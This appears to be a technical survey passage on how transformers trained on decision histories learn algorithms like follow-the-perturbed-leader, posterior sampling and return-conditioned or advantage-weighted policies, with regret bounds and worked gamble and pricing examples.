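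Playing a generalised quantal response in every round is the same as running follow-the-perturbed-leader. In the first half of their theorem, Park and colleagues show that the ideal model adds this kind of noise, so they can use existing proofs about follow-the-perturbed-leader for the second half.

*The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) explains why the algorithm works by comparing the real player with an imaginary one who has the same random noise but can include the current round's payoffs in the totals before choosing. The imaginary player does nearly as well as the best fixed action, apart from a small loss due to the noise. Including the current round changes which action has the highest noisy total only when the totals are close together. If the noise is large compared with a single payoff, that seldom happens, so the two players nearly always make the same choice.

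Too little noise makes the choices easy to exploit, and too much makes them poor. A bound from Abernethy, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Online Linear Optimization via Smoothing*, contains both costs. For d actions with losses between −1 and 1, and a noise scale of ηₜ in round t,

regret after T rounds ≤ √(2 ln d) × (η_T + 1/η₁ + 1/η₂ + … + 1/η_T)

The term η_T accounts for the regret caused by the noise, and the sum accounts for the regret caused by letting single rounds change the choice. The sum grows in proportion to T if the noise is constant, and η_T does if the noise is proportional to t. If the noise is σ√t, both grow only as fast as √T, and Park and colleagues simplify the bound to 4(σ + 1/σ)√(T ln d).

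Their model has exactly this noise scale, because a player in round t has seen t − 1 losses. The square root comes from applying Bayes' rule to data with no opponent, but it is also the rate that protects a player against an opponent.

The guarantee still depends on σ, which the training data fixes. With σ = 1 and two actions, the bound after 10,000 rounds is 666 points, or about 0.07 per round. With σ = 0.01, the bound is over 33,000 points, so it guarantees nothing because the maximum possible loss is 20,000. A model trained on very precise contexts would play almost like follow-the-leader.

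Sampling at a temperature near zero has the same effect, because it removes the randomness that an opponent can't predict.

If the noise follows the double exponential distribution instead of the Gaussian, follow-the-perturbed-leader becomes the logit choice rule applied to total losses, which computer scientists call the Hedge algorithm. So the formula that describes a person's noisy choice between two gambles is also, with a suitable λ, a standard method for playing against an unknown opponent.

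### What the formal statement adds

The full theorem, in the paper's appendix, gives separate bounds for four settings. The bound above covers the setting with full information and a fixed benchmark. The other three settings require preprocessing the model's input.

With bandit feedback, the model receives only the loss of the action it took. Dividing that loss by the probability with which the model chose the action, and entering zero for all other actions, gives estimates that are correct on average. For example, if the model took an action with a probability of 25% and lost 4 points, its next input would show a loss of 16 for that action, and 25% of 16 is 4. Regret then grows roughly as d√(T ln d) × ln T, which is faster than with full information but slower than T.

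The remaining two settings use "dynamic regret", which compares the player with the best action in each round. Nobody can keep this low if the losses change freely, so the theorem assumes a limit on their total change, V. The method erases the model's history at regular intervals, more often when V is larger, so that old losses don't distort its choices. With full information, dynamic regret grows at most as (V ln d)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). The theorem guarantees these bounds only for simple algorithms that use the trained model, and a model that read its whole raw history would not achieve them.

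The result also implies that if every player in a game has no regret, the average of their joint play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a pattern of play in which no player would gain by switching to one fixed action throughout.

Park and colleagues' model picks each action with the probability that it is best, which is the definition of posterior sampling. Their result therefore differs less than it seems from the work they contrast it with, which shows that pre-trained transformers carry out posterior sampling. Posterior sampling can do badly against an opponent, but *Bayesian Algorithms for Adversarial Online Learning* (2025) shows that, with full information, it is a special case of follow-the-perturbed-leader even when an opponent sets the payoffs. How well it does depends on the feedback and the prior, which determine how much noise the player adds.

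### If the labels are noisy human choices

The theorem depends most heavily on the labels. People who fill in a survey may misremember or answer carelessly, and most records of decisions contain no survey at all. The averaging result of Weihs and colleagues implies that a model trained on noisy labels predicts the average of people's noisy policies over the possible true losses. Its randomness therefore comes from both the missing information and the people.

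They behave differently over time. Suppose the person who supplies the label knows the true losses but adds a Gaussian error with standard deviation ω (omega) to each before choosing. The variance of this error adds to the variance of the model's own uncertainty, and with a flat prior the noise scale becomes

ηₜ = √(σ²t + ω²t²)

For long records this is close to ωt, so it grows as fast as a steady lead does. With σ = ω = 1 and an average lead of half a point, the model takes the better action 62% of the time after 4 rounds and 63% after 16, instead of 76% and 92%, and it never gets above 64%, however long the record. In an environment where that lead persists, it loses about 0.18 points a round, so its regret grows linearly. The model can learn more about the true losses from more context, but more context can't make the labels less noisy.

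A low temperature would remove this kind of human noise, but it would also remove the protection against an opponent. A designer with noisy labels has to choose between removing the noise and keeping the protection, or find a way to add the right amount of noise back afterwards.

A shared bias is worse because a longer record makes the model choose the wrong action more often. Suppose everyone who supplies labels overestimates the better action's loss by 1 point a round. The model then takes that action 24% of the time after 4 rounds with a total lead of 2, and only 8% of the time after 16 rounds with a lead of 8. These percentages are the earlier ones subtracted from 100, because the bias turns a true lead of half a point a round into an apparent deficit of half a point.

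Assumption 1 also rules out the case where people choose after reading the same history as the model, because their choices then depend on the observations and not on z alone. In that case, the model learns their policy, including any systematic mistakes they make in reading the history, and the theorem gives no reason to expect low regret.

### Gaussian errors and independent observations

Park and colleagues relax the assumption about the prior by letting the true losses follow almost any smooth distribution, as long as the losses are independent of one another and the density is positive everywhere. With a long enough record, the observations outweigh the prior. The error from treating the prior as Gaussian shrinks as 1/t, so over T rounds it adds at most a term of order d² ln T to the regret. They prove this for the two full-information settings.

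Their proof still uses Gaussian observation errors, and the result can fail with other errors. Suppose every observation is within 1 point of the truth. If action 1's observed loss is then more than 2 points lower than action 2's in a single round, action 1 must be better, and the ideal model always chooses it from then on. An opponent could arrange one such round and then give action 1 high losses. That history would be impossible under the training distribution, so the training objective doesn't determine what the model would do next. Gaussian errors avoid this problem because they can be any size, so no history is impossible.

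The film example is only loosely Gaussian. Clicks are whole numbers and can't be negative, and a famous poster may attract clicks from people who don't want to watch the film. Park and colleagues use the example to show how text could contain noisy evidence together with a good label, and it does that well enough, but it isn't evidence that the errors in real text are Gaussian.

The proof also assumes that errors in different rounds are independent once the true losses are fixed. Real observations often share a source of error, as when several reviewers have all read the same critic. If the errors in any two rounds have a correlation of 0.25, an action that leads by an average of half a point over 16 rounds gets a probability of 74% instead of 92%. More rounds with the same average lead could not raise this above 76%, because the shared part of the error never averages out. A model trained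 on such data should still be uncertain, but the noise on its totals eventually grows in proportion to t, so the no-regret guarantee no longer holds.

The theorem requires independence only in the training data. The losses given to the model later can follow any pattern, which makes the theorem surprising and also makes it depend heavily on its last assumption.

### A model that is expressive enough

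The theorem assumes that the model reaches the lowest possible loss, and so predicts correctly for every possible history up to length T. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) likewise requires, for this kind of result, that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training fully converges.

Most of those histories would never appear in real training data. For example, follow-the-leader does badly on a sequence in which the action with the lower loss, out of two, changes every round. If the errors are independent, the chance of this happening for 100 rounds is at most 1 in 2⁹⁹, or less than 1 in 10²⁹, so no training set would contain an example. The formula gives the ideal model's behaviour on such a sequence, but an actual network would have to generalise from much more ordinary histories.

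*Next-Token Prediction and Regret Minimization* (Mohri, Sanford and colleagues, 2026) shows that training loss can be a poor guide to this. The model predicts the opponent's next move, and a fixed rule turns the prediction into an action. If the rule always takes the best response, then for any model there is a game in which an opponent can cause linear regret. But a logit response to a simple prediction based on counts of past moves has no regret.

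Adding noise to the response isn't enough if the prediction ignores the history. A model that always gives the next bit a one-third chance of being 1 will nearly always guess 0, so an opponent who always plays 1 beats it. (The paper has the opponent play 0, which must be a slip.)

Mohri and colleagues then prove that any model with an unlimited context can be closely approximated by one with no regret. The no-regret model makes the same predictions as the original until its regret becomes suspiciously high, and then switches to counting. On ordinary data it almost never switches, so the two models assign nearly the same probabilities to whole sequences. Their training losses are therefore almost identical, even though the original may be easy for an opponent to exploit and the no-regret model is safe. Mohri and colleagues point out that two distributions this close can't be distinguished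 efficiently using ordinary training samples.

If the context is limited to the most recent half of a game's length, some models have no close low-regret approximation with the same context length. A longer context solves this.

Training can produce a version of the model with vanishing regret if the data includes the right examples. Mohri and colleagues trained small transformers on sequences of 1,024 bits. They added counting sequences on which the original model did badly, and computed the loss on those sequences only from the point where the model began to do badly. The resulting network had vanishing regret on all eight test distributions and did as well as the original on the data the original was built for. However, the test bits came from fixed or slowly drifting probabilities, not from an opponent who reacted to the network.

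### Commercial language models

The developers of the models that Park and colleagues tested have not published the details of their training data, so outsiders cannot check Assumption 1. Park and colleagues call their explanation hypothetical and say its assumptions may not hold for models like GPT-4. In particular, the labels assumed to be optimal for the hidden situation may be wrong or missing.

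They do suggest how ordinary text might come closer to the assumption than it seems. In a discussion of a factual question, the true answer could serve as z and different users' answers as the noisy observations. Text unrelated to decisions wouldn't matter, because the assumption only has to hold for text that follows a prompt asking for a decision. The assumption is plausible for questions that somebody eventually settles. But text about choosing a job or investment usually records what a person decided, and seldom what would have been best.

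Developers also train commercial models after pre-training, often with rewards for good answers. The theorem covers only the prediction objective, so we can't infer from it whether this later training keeps the noise, removes it or replaces it with something else. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that reasons at length before it answers, because in Assumption 1 the label comes straight after the observations.

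Park and colleagues found that a generalised quantal response matched GPT-4's behaviour in many ordinary tasks, but not in the adversarial tasks where GPT-4 failed. Even a good fit would be weak evidence for the explanation, because many kinds of chooser take an action more often when its past losses are lower. The evidence would be stronger if the noise on the total losses grew with the square root of the record's length, and if training the same network on less precise observations increased that noise.

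## Theory: which learning algorithm a transformer picks up from decision histories

In the main setting of Park and colleagues, the model's input lists the losses of every action, so it doesn't matter who played the earlier rounds. Most decision records show rewards only for the actions taken, and when a model acts, its input will also include a history produced by its own choices. What the model learns then depends on both who made the choices in the training histories and who supplied the labels.

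*Transformers as Decision Makers* (Lin, Bai and Mei, 2024) separates the algorithm that generates the decision history from the one that supplies the actions to be learned. The training data covers many tasks, such as bandits with different average rewards. In each task, a "context algorithm" plays T rounds, producing a history of situations, actions and rewards. An "expert algorithm" then supplies a target action for every round. The expert need not be skilled, but it may use the true task and the whole history, including later rounds. The transformer learns to predict each target with a cross-entropy loss, using only the history up to the current round.

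With enough data, the model approaches the expert's average policy given that partial history:

q(a | history so far) = E[expert's probability of a | history so far]

The average runs over all the tasks and later rounds that fit the history. This is the averaging result of Weihs and colleagues, applied to a context that records somebody learning. The formula's meaning depends on the target.

### Copying a learner as it improves

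In *In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022) took the targets from the history itself. They ran a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which improves by trial and error, separately on each of many tasks. In a method they call Algorithm Distillation, they saved everything the algorithm did, from its first unskilled attempts to its final skilled ones, and trained a transformer to predict each next action. The context algorithm and the expert algorithm are the same here, so the ideal model copies that algorithm. To predict the actions of an algorithm that keeps improving, the model has to work out from the history how good the algorithm is now and what its next improvement will be.

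One of their tasks, Dark Room, is a 9 by 9 grid with a reward on one hidden square, which stays the same across episodes. With its weights fixed, the transformer learned to reach new goals from its own earlier episodes, which were kept in its context. In a test on one of the grid tasks, it improved only when the context could hold about one episode or more, and near-optimal learning needed two to four.

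The transformer also needed less experience than the algorithm it was copying. This is because the source algorithm ran many copies in parallel and each saved history contained only one copy's experience, so performance improved faster in each history than it did relative to the total experience. With a source that ran only one copy, Laskin and colleagues got a similar speed-up by keeping only every tenth episode.

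A log of people playing a bandit task is the same kind of dataset, with people as the source. The ideal model copies how they learn, including their noise. Lin and colleagues point out that if the source plays badly, training on more histories won't make the model play well.

A player's history is also evidence of what kind of player they are. In the earlier crowd, half the people choose at random and half take the better gamble 96% of the time, so the model predicts a 73% chance that a new player's first choice will be the better gamble. After five good choices in a row, the player is probably one of the careful half, and the prediction rises to 94%. If the model plays by itself at τ = 1, its own choices fill the history, so they gradually come to match one of the two types, careful in about half of its runs and random in the rest.

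### Imitating an expert who already knows the answer

Laskin and colleagues compared their method with "expert distillation", where the histories come only from players who have finished learning. Suppose the expert in a two-option bandit knows the better option and takes it every round. Each training history is then all "left" or all "right". The ideal model picks a side at random in the first round and keeps repeating it regardless of the rewards, because no expert in the data ever switched. Half the time it picks the wrong side and never switches.

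The experiments fit this account. The models were trained on bandits with ten options, or "arms", where the odd-numbered arms were usually rewarding. On such bandits, expert distillation did better than random guessing but much worse than Algorithm Distillation. When the even-numbered arms were usually rewarding instead, Algorithm Distillation still did nearly as well as its source algorithm, while expert distillation did poorly. In a Dark Room experiment, both models started from part of a learner's history. Expert distillation improved slightly and then stayed at about that level, while Algorithm Distillation kept improving until it was nearly optimal.

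### An algorithm or a shortcut?

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Caution when interpreting DeepMind's In-context RL paper*, questions whether the transformer learned anything as general as reinforcement learning. Dark Room has only 81 possible goals, and they don't move. A model could therefore succeed by returning to the place where an earlier episode ended in a reward, and wandering if none had. The essay also explains the failure of expert distillation without invoking learning algorithms. Every expert episode ends in a reward, so the data contains no failures from which a model could learn to change course.

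One reader replied that the model might have distilled some of the algorithm even if a shortcut explains part of the result, and that later work would try harder tasks. Another asked why the transformer was so bad at imitating a bad learner if it had learned to copy the whole course of training. The thinned-out histories partly explain this, but a model that simply went straight back to a rewarded square would also appear to learn very fast.

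The other experiments don't settle which algorithm the transformer learned. One grid task has a hidden key and door, with 6,561 possible combinations of locations, and the transformer did well after training on fewer than 2,000 of them. But it could also have done this by remembering the two locations and returning to them. The bandit with even-numbered arms is better evidence, since a preference for odd arms would have failed there, but a simple rule like "repeat what was rewarded" might still do fairly well.

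If a shortcut predicts the training histories as well as the full algorithm does, the training loss can't show which one a model has learned. To tell them apart, the essay proposes training a model on Dark Room and testing whether it can learn a different kind of task, such as collecting keys to unlock boxes. The same problem applies to human data, because a model that predicts people well in one simple bandit task may have learned a shortcut that works only there.

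### Optimal actions as targets

Lee, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Supervised Pretraining Can Learn In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, kept the histories but changed the training targets. Their Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT) reads a history from a task and a current situation, and is trained to predict the best action in that situation. The history can come from almost any player, even one who chooses at random. To play a new task, DPT starts with an empty history, then repeatedly samples an action from its predicted probabilities and adds the action and its reward to the history.

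Sampling from the ideal DPT's predictions is posterior sampling, as it was for the ideal model of Park and colleagues. Lee and colleagues prove that the ideal DPT and posterior sampling produce any given sequence of actions with the same probability. They assume that the network fits the training distribution exactly for every possible history, and that the training data covers all the histories that could come up. Only statistical tests can show whether a trained network behaves this way.

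They also assume that whoever made the histories acted only on what the history records. They call this "compliance". To see why it matters, write the probability of a task given a history, using Bayes' rule:

P(task | history) ∝ P(task) × ∏ P(action | earlier history) × P(reward | action, task)

The product runs over the rounds. If the player had no private information, the factor for the actions is the same for every task and cancels out. The ideal model is therefore the same whether a good algorithm or a poor one produced the histories, as long as both could have produced the same histories. This does not hold when the player is an expert who knows the task, because the choices then reveal the answer, as they did in expert distillation.

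The effect of human noise therefore depends on whether it is in the context or the labels. A log of careless people's decisions can serve as context for DPT without making the ideal model careless, provided that those people acted only on what the log records. However, the model's predictions would reproduce any carelessness in the labels.

In tasks with several steps, posterior sampling draws one possible task and follows the best plan for it through a whole episode. A model that sampled afresh at every step could head for one goal and then switch to another partway through. For their proof, Lee and colleagues therefore trained the model to also read the situations and actions from the current episode. Their experiments used the simpler version without this history, which they describe as an approximation. In bandits the two versions are the same.

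A DPT can beat the algorithm that made its histories. In a linear bandit, each option has d known or unknown features and its average reward is a weighted sum of them, so trying one option gives information about the others. Lee and colleagues used histories from a version of posterior sampling that ignored this information. That algorithm's regret bound over K rounds grows as √(AK) for A options, while DPT's grows as d√K. With 100 options and two features, the leading terms are 10√K and 2√K, leaving out constants and logarithms. DPT learns how the options are related from the optimal-action labels, even though the algorithm that made the histories never used those relationships.

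Labels of this quality are rarely available outside simulators. Lin and colleagues also cover "approximate DPT", in which someone estimates the best action after reading the complete history. It works if the distribution of these estimates is close to the probability that each action is best given that history, and any difference adds to the error. Lee and colleagues used labels from agents trained by reinforcement learning, and performance fell only slightly. People who label past decisions with hindsight might do as well, but the theory does not imply that their errors would be small.

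### What it costs to learn from somebody else's history

The assumption of a perfect fit hides a practical problem. DPT may train on histories from a random player, but once it acts, it reads histories made by a much better player, itself. Lin and colleagues give a bound that includes the cost. If each reward is between −1 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ the total rewards of the trained model and its ideal version over T rounds differ by at most

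c T² √R × ( √(ln(N T/δ) / n) + √ε )

Here n is the number of training histories, N measures how many different algorithms the network can represent, ε is the error of the best of these, and c is a constant. R is the mismatch factor. To calculate it, take the histories that the ideal model would produce, multiply together the ratios

(ideal model's probability of the action) / (context algorithm's probability of the action)

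for all T rounds, and average the result.

In Algorithm Distillation both algorithms are the same, so R is 1. If the ideal model instead takes the better gamble 73% of the time and the context algorithm picks either gamble with equal probability, each round multiplies R by (0.73² + 0.27²)/0.5, or about 1.21, and R exceeds 200 million after 100 rounds. If the ideal model always takes the better gamble, R doubles each round and reaches about 10³⁰ after 100 rounds. The number of histories needed for the same guarantee grows in proportion to R.

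A player who flips a coin for 100 rounds will almost never choose the same option 95 times, but a good player often will. Training data from coin-flipping players therefore contains hardly any histories like those the model will later be given.

This is a worst-case bound, and actual networks can generalise from shorter or less extreme histories. Lee and colleagues' DPT matched standard bandit algorithms after training on randomly generated histories, though they had deliberately varied these so that some concentrated on a single option. The bound is also loose when R is 1. For a copy of LinUCB, a standard algorithm for linear bandits, it requires roughly T^6.5 histories to reduce the error from training to the level of LinUCB's own regret, or about 10¹³ histories for a game of 100 rounds.

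### Training on the model's own histories

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Training and Generalization of Pretrained Transformer for Sequential Decision Making*, address the mismatch for problems where an action affects the reward but not the next situation, such as bandits, setting prices, and deciding how much stock to buy before demand is known. In a simulator, the best action for these problems is easy to calculate for any history the model has produced.

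Training a model to copy the algorithm that produced its histories, as in Algorithm Distillation, avoids the mismatch, but then the model can't be expected to beat that algorithm. Wang and colleagues instead keep the optimal-action labels and change the histories. For the first 50 of 130 training rounds, a fixed rule generates all the histories. After that, the rule generates only a third, and the current version of the transformer generates the rest by playing new simulated tasks. The labels still give the best action, so the model learns what it should have done in situations that its own choices led to.

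Mixing in these histories doesn't change what the ideal model would do, because the best prediction for a particular history doesn't depend on how often that history occurs. But a real network makes errors, and the mixture reduces them on the histories the final model produces. Wang and colleagues' error bound has one term for the distance between the fixed rule's histories and the final model's, and another for the distance between the histories of an earlier version of the model and those of the final one. The second distance should shrink as training converges.

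In their tests, the mixture clearly lowered regret in bandits and in the stock problem, and it also helped DPT's original network design. Models did about equally well when the fixed rule supplied 10%, 33% or 66% of the histories in the mixed phase, but worse at 90%.

This remedy is hard to apply to records of human decisions. A researcher can't ask the same people what they would have done after the model's choices, and without a simulator nobody knows the best action either.

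### Sampling, the most probable action and the average

Even a model with perfect predictions needs a rule for turning them into actions, and that rule determines whether it explores. Suppose option A always gives 5 points. Option B always gives 10 points in 40% of tasks and always gives 0 in the other 60%. Trying B once reveals which kind of task it is. Before that, the ideal model assigns B a 40% probability of being the best option.

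A model that samples from its predictions takes 2.5 rounds on average to try B. A model that always takes the most probable action chooses A every time, so it never learns about B and loses 5 points a round in the tasks where B is better. Averaging makes sense only if actions are quantities. If the player could split a stake between the options, the average would put 40% on B and reveal B's value immediately.

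| How the model acts | What it does about B | Expected regret after 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Samples at τ = 1 | Tries it with 40% probability each round until it knows | 6 |
| Takes the most probable action | Never tries it | 200 |
| Takes the average, if stakes can be split | Puts 40% of the first stake on it | 2.4 |

Lowering the temperature therefore increases regret here, which it didn't do with the two known gambles. At τ = 0.5 expected regret rises from 6 to 7.5, and with τ near zero it reaches 200. Lee and colleagues sample DPT's actions while it is collecting its own data, but take the most probable action when the data is fixed and there is nothing left to explore.

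Averaging works well in this example, but it can be the worst choice in others. Wang and colleagues show that the training loss determines which rule a model learns. If the model chooses among separate options and is trained with cross-entropy loss, it learns posterior sampling. If the action is a number and the loss is the squared error, the ideal model outputs the average of the possible best actions. With the absolute error, it outputs their median.

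They then construct a pricing problem in which charging the average of the possible best prices never reveals which one is right. A shop faces one of two equally likely markets. At price p, average demand is 2 − p in the first and 0.8 − 0.2p in the second. The best price is 1 in the first market and 2 in the second, so the model charges 1.5. At that price, average demand is 0.5 in both markets and the random variation is also the same, so sales provide no evidence about which market it is. The model therefore charges 1.5 in every round. It loses 0.25 a round in the first market and 0.05 in the second, so its regret grows linearly.

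A model that sampled one of the two best prices would soon have enough data to tell which market it was in, because average demand at either price differs by 0.4 between the markets. If the random variation has a standard deviation of 1, as in the paper's example, the odds in favour of the true market typically reach about 3,000 to 1 after 100 rounds.

Wang and colleagues did not see linear regret in their experiments, and they offer an explanation. A trained network doesn't hit the ideal action exactly, and its errors serve as a kind of exploration. Their bound for this has the form

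regret ≤ constant × (E × T + ln k / I)

E is the reward lost per round through the errors, k is the number of possible tasks, and I is the least information a round gives about which task is the true one. Small errors lose little reward, but they also give little information about the task. In the pricing problem, charging 1.6 instead of 1.5 changes the difference in demand from zero to only 0.08, so reaching odds of 3,000 to 1 would take about 2,500 rounds. A designer who doesn't want to rely on lucky errors can make the model take a random action now and then.

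### Why the models did well in short games

Wang and colleagues tested their transformers for 100 rounds on a 20-armed bandit, a linear bandit, a pricing problem and a stock problem. The transformers had lower average regret over 100 runs than the standard algorithms on all four problems.

Part of the transformer's advantage is unsurprising, because it was trained on tasks from the same distribution, whereas the standard algorithms started without that knowledge. They are also designed to do well in the long run, so they spend more early rounds exploring. In a game of 50 or 100 rounds, much of that exploration never leads to enough extra reward to justify it, so a greedier algorithm does better.

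To tell the two explanations apart, the researchers used problems with only four possible tasks and gave posterior sampling and posterior averaging the exact task distribution. The transformer still beat posterior sampling on the bandit and posterior averaging on the linear bandit. It explored less than posterior sampling and more than posterior averaging.

A trained network can earn more reward than the ideal model, because the ideal model is the one that best predicts the optimal action. The training loss doesn't account for the value of gathering information that will be useful later or of avoiding exploration that won't be, so a small departure from the best prediction can raise the reward. This also limits what we can conclude from the theory, since the theorem describes the ideal model and these networks differed from it enough to change the results.

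The transformer kept its lead in the stock problem when the game ran for 200 rounds, twice as long as in training, and in the pricing problem when sales were more or less variable than before. These changes are fairly mild, and the results don't show how the model would do in a very long game, where early exploration has time to improve later results.

### Policy improvement and changing environments

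The results so far treat the network mostly as a black box. Liang and Lai (2026), in *Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement*, show how a single simplified attention layer could carry out a step of reinforcement learning. One of their examples is SARSA, an algorithm that estimates the value of an action as w·φ, where φ is a list of features of the situation and action, and w is a list of weights. After n steps of play it updates the weights:

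new w = w + (α/n) × Σ (r + γ w·φ′ − w·φ) φ

The bracket compares the old estimate, w·φ, with the reward r plus γ times the estimated value of the next step, w·φ′. If the second quantity is larger, the update raises the estimate, and α scales the change. Liang and Lai write down attention weights that compute this sum exactly, and do the same for an actor-critic method, which adjusts the policy as well as the value estimates.

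They also prove that training can find such weights, with the error shrinking exponentially if training starts close enough to a solution and the tasks are varied enough. They describe this as the first convergence guarantee for in-context reinforcement learning. But their network learns from the updated w that a teacher algorithm calculates at each step, not from actions. Records of human choices don't include these updates, so the result doesn't establish what a transformer would learn from such records.

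The earlier theory also assumes that each task stays the same throughout a history. If the rewards change, a faithful copy of LinUCB can do badly because it keeps relying on old evidence. Chen, Ito and Imaizumi (2025), in *Optimal Dynamic Regret by Transformers for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a transformer can implement a strategy that discards outdated information and starts again. Like Park and colleagues in their settings with changing losses, they bound dynamic regret. For a game of 10,000 rounds with three sudden changes whose sizes add up to 1, the main terms of the bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms, are 10,000 for a copy of LinUCB, 1,000 for a copy of posterior sampling and 200 for their transformer.

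These figures leave out the error from training. That part of the bound still contains T² and the square root of a mismatch factor, so the exponential problem remains. The proof also assumes that the network can closely represent the algorithm it learns from.

In their survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, Run and Ding (2026) point out that a longer history is not always better evidence when the environment can change. Old rewards may mislead the model, then become useful again if earlier conditions return. A good average reward doesn't show that a model can cope with this, because the model may have done well before the change and badly afterwards. Run and Ding recommend measuring how quickly a model recovers after each change, and list the theory of limited, outdated and conflicting contexts among the open problems.

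## Theory: what recorded rewards add and what unrecorded information costs

Labels of optimal actions are rare outside simulators, but many logs record how each choice turned out, such as the points won on a gamble or who won a game. Plain imitation gives good and bad choices the same weight in the loss. A training method that uses these recorded rewards can give the good choices more weight, so the model may do better than the people in the log.

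### Asking for a high return

The Decision Transformer, introduced in 2021, is trained to predict each action in a recorded episode from the current situation, the earlier steps and the "return-to-go", which is the total reward from that step to the end. To use the model, someone enters the return they want, and the model does what people did in episodes that earned that much. After each step, the program subtracts the reward received from the return-to-go and gives the model the remainder for the next step.

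By Bayes' rule, the ideal model chooses with probabilities

P(action | situation, return) ∝ P(action | situation) × P(return | situation, action)

The first factor is the behaviour policy. The second is the chance that the action leads to exactly the requested return. This chance can be high even if the action is bad on average.

In *You Can't Count on Luck*, Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022) use a one-step game to show the problem. Three actions appear equally often in the log. A safe action always gives 1 point. A gamble gives 1 point half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5 points. A second gamble never gives exactly 1 point.

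Of the records with a return of 1, two-thirds come from the safe action and one-third from people who gambled and won. A model conditioned on a return of 1 therefore gambles a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average (2/3 × 1 − 1/3 × 2.5). More data doesn't help, because the model imitates only the records with a return of 1, which exclude the lost gambles. In the experiment, a Decision Transformer scored −0.02 at best.

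Always taking the most probable action would solve this game. But if people had taken the gamble three times as often as the safe action, 60% of the 1-point returns would come from gambling, so the gamble would be the most probable action.

Asking the model for a higher reward can also make its choices worse. Suppose the better of our two gambles always gives 10 points, while the other gives 20 points 40% of the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of 8. A model asked for 20 points always takes the worse gamble, because people only ever got 20 points by taking it.

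Paster and colleagues prove that a model trained this way hits its target every time if and only if

P(next situation | history) = P(next situation | history, return = target)

Knowing the final return must not reveal anything about how the environment will respond to the actions. Games without luck meet this condition. The model must also read the whole history. An earlier draft of the proof covered models that read only the current situation, but other researchers found a counterexample.

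Even without luck, return conditioning needs a log that contains complete episodes with a high return. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Free from Bellman Completeness*, show that it can then work well and can need a much smaller network than methods that estimate the value of each action. But it can't combine the good parts of different episodes. Suppose a task has two decisions, each worth 10 points if made correctly, and everyone in the log gets exactly one of them right. No episode earned 20 points, so the training loss doesn't determine what the model will do when asked for 20. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues prove that such failures can happen even if the log contains every action in every situation.

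Paster and colleagues propose a method called ESPER to correct for luck. It sorts episodes into groups that reveal as little as possible about the environment's random responses, and replaces each episode's return with its group's average. In the gambling game, a group can contain all episodes with the same action, so winning and losing gambles both get the label −2.5. A model asked for 1 point then always takes the safe action. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where a win is worth 1 point, ESPER scored 0.81 and the Decision Transformer 0.57. Increasing the training data from 5% of the 5 million steps to all of them didn't improve the return-conditioned model.

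Return conditioning can still improve on plain imitation when its conditions hold only roughly. Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, trained a small transformer on every possible game of tic-tac-toe. Counting a draw as half a point, the model averaged 0.57 points per game without conditioning and 0.71 when conditioned on a win, moving first against a random opponent.

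### Giving better choices more weight

Dong, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning From Suboptimal Historical Data*, change the training loss instead. Their Decision Importance Transformer (DIT) learns from histories of many tasks, as DPT does, but without labels of the optimal actions. It multiplies the loss for each recorded action by a weight:

loss = −E[exp(A(s, a)/η) × ln q(a | s, task)]

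Here q is the model's policy and A(s, a) is the "advantage" of action a in situation s. The advantage is how much more reward the action brings, on average, than the recorded person's usual behaviour there, assuming the person continues as usual afterwards. The researcher chooses η, which is unrelated to the noise scale ηₜ in the theorem of Park and colleagues. A smaller η favours better actions more strongly.

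In any one situation, the model with the lowest loss is

q(a | s) = b(a | s) × exp(A(s, a)/η) / Z(s)

where b is the behaviour policy and Z(s) makes the probabilities sum to one. The same policy maximises

E[A(s, a)] − η × KL(q ‖ b)

The first term rewards good actions, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises departures from what people did. The two objectives match exactly if each weight is divided by Z(s). DIT omits this division, which affects only how much each situation counts when the network has to compromise between situations.

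For a person who follows the logit rule, the effect is easy to calculate. In a one-step problem, b(a) is proportional to exp(λv(a)), where v(a) is the action's value. The advantage is v(a) minus the person's average reward. That average is the same for every action, so it cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled, which leaves

q(a) ∝ exp(λv(a)) × exp(v(a)/η) = exp((λ + 1/η) v(a))

Dong and colleagues used η = 1 throughout. With that value and λ = 0.5, the new λ is 1.5, and the model chooses the better of our two gambles 95% of the time instead of 73%.

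Lowering the temperature multiplies λ, whereas weighting by rewards adds to it. Somebody who chooses at random has a λ of zero, which no temperature can change, but weighting raises it to 1/η. The difference is even more useful when people share a bias, because the added part depends on the true values. In the earlier example, people with λ = 0.5 saw the 10-point gamble as worth only 7, and lowering the temperature made the model choose the worse gamble more often. Weighting has the opposite effect:

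| Training | Noise only: better gamble chosen | Shared bias: better gamble chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 73% | 38% |
| η = 4 | 82% | 50% |
| η = 2 | 88% | 62% |
| η = 1 | 95% | 82% |
| η = 0.5 | 99% | 97% |

This works only if the log contains the better action, since a probability of zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. The weights must also be calculated from each action's average reward, because single rewards would favour lucky outcomes again. If η is 5 and the worse gamble gives 20 points 40% of the time and nothing otherwise, its average weight would be 22 (0.4 × exp(20/5) + 0.6), against 7 for a gamble that always gives 10.

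DIT therefore estimates the averages first. Each task appears in too few records to estimate its advantages separately, so DIT trains two additional transformers on all the tasks together. Both predict later rewards from the earlier part of a record, but one also receives the action as input. The difference between their predictions is the estimated advantage.

Dong and colleagues prove a lower bound on the improvement for the case where the advantages are known:

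gain ≥ ηD/(1 − γ) − 2γM√(D/2)/(1 − γ)²

D is the average divergence of the new policy from the old one, and M is the new policy's largest average advantage in any situation. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. In a one-step problem γ is zero, so the gain is at least ηD, which is never negative. For the two gambles with η = 1, the bound is 0.17 points and the actual gain is 0.44. With γ = 0.8, as in the experiments, the bound becomes 5ηD − 40M√(D/2), which is positive only if the advantages are small.

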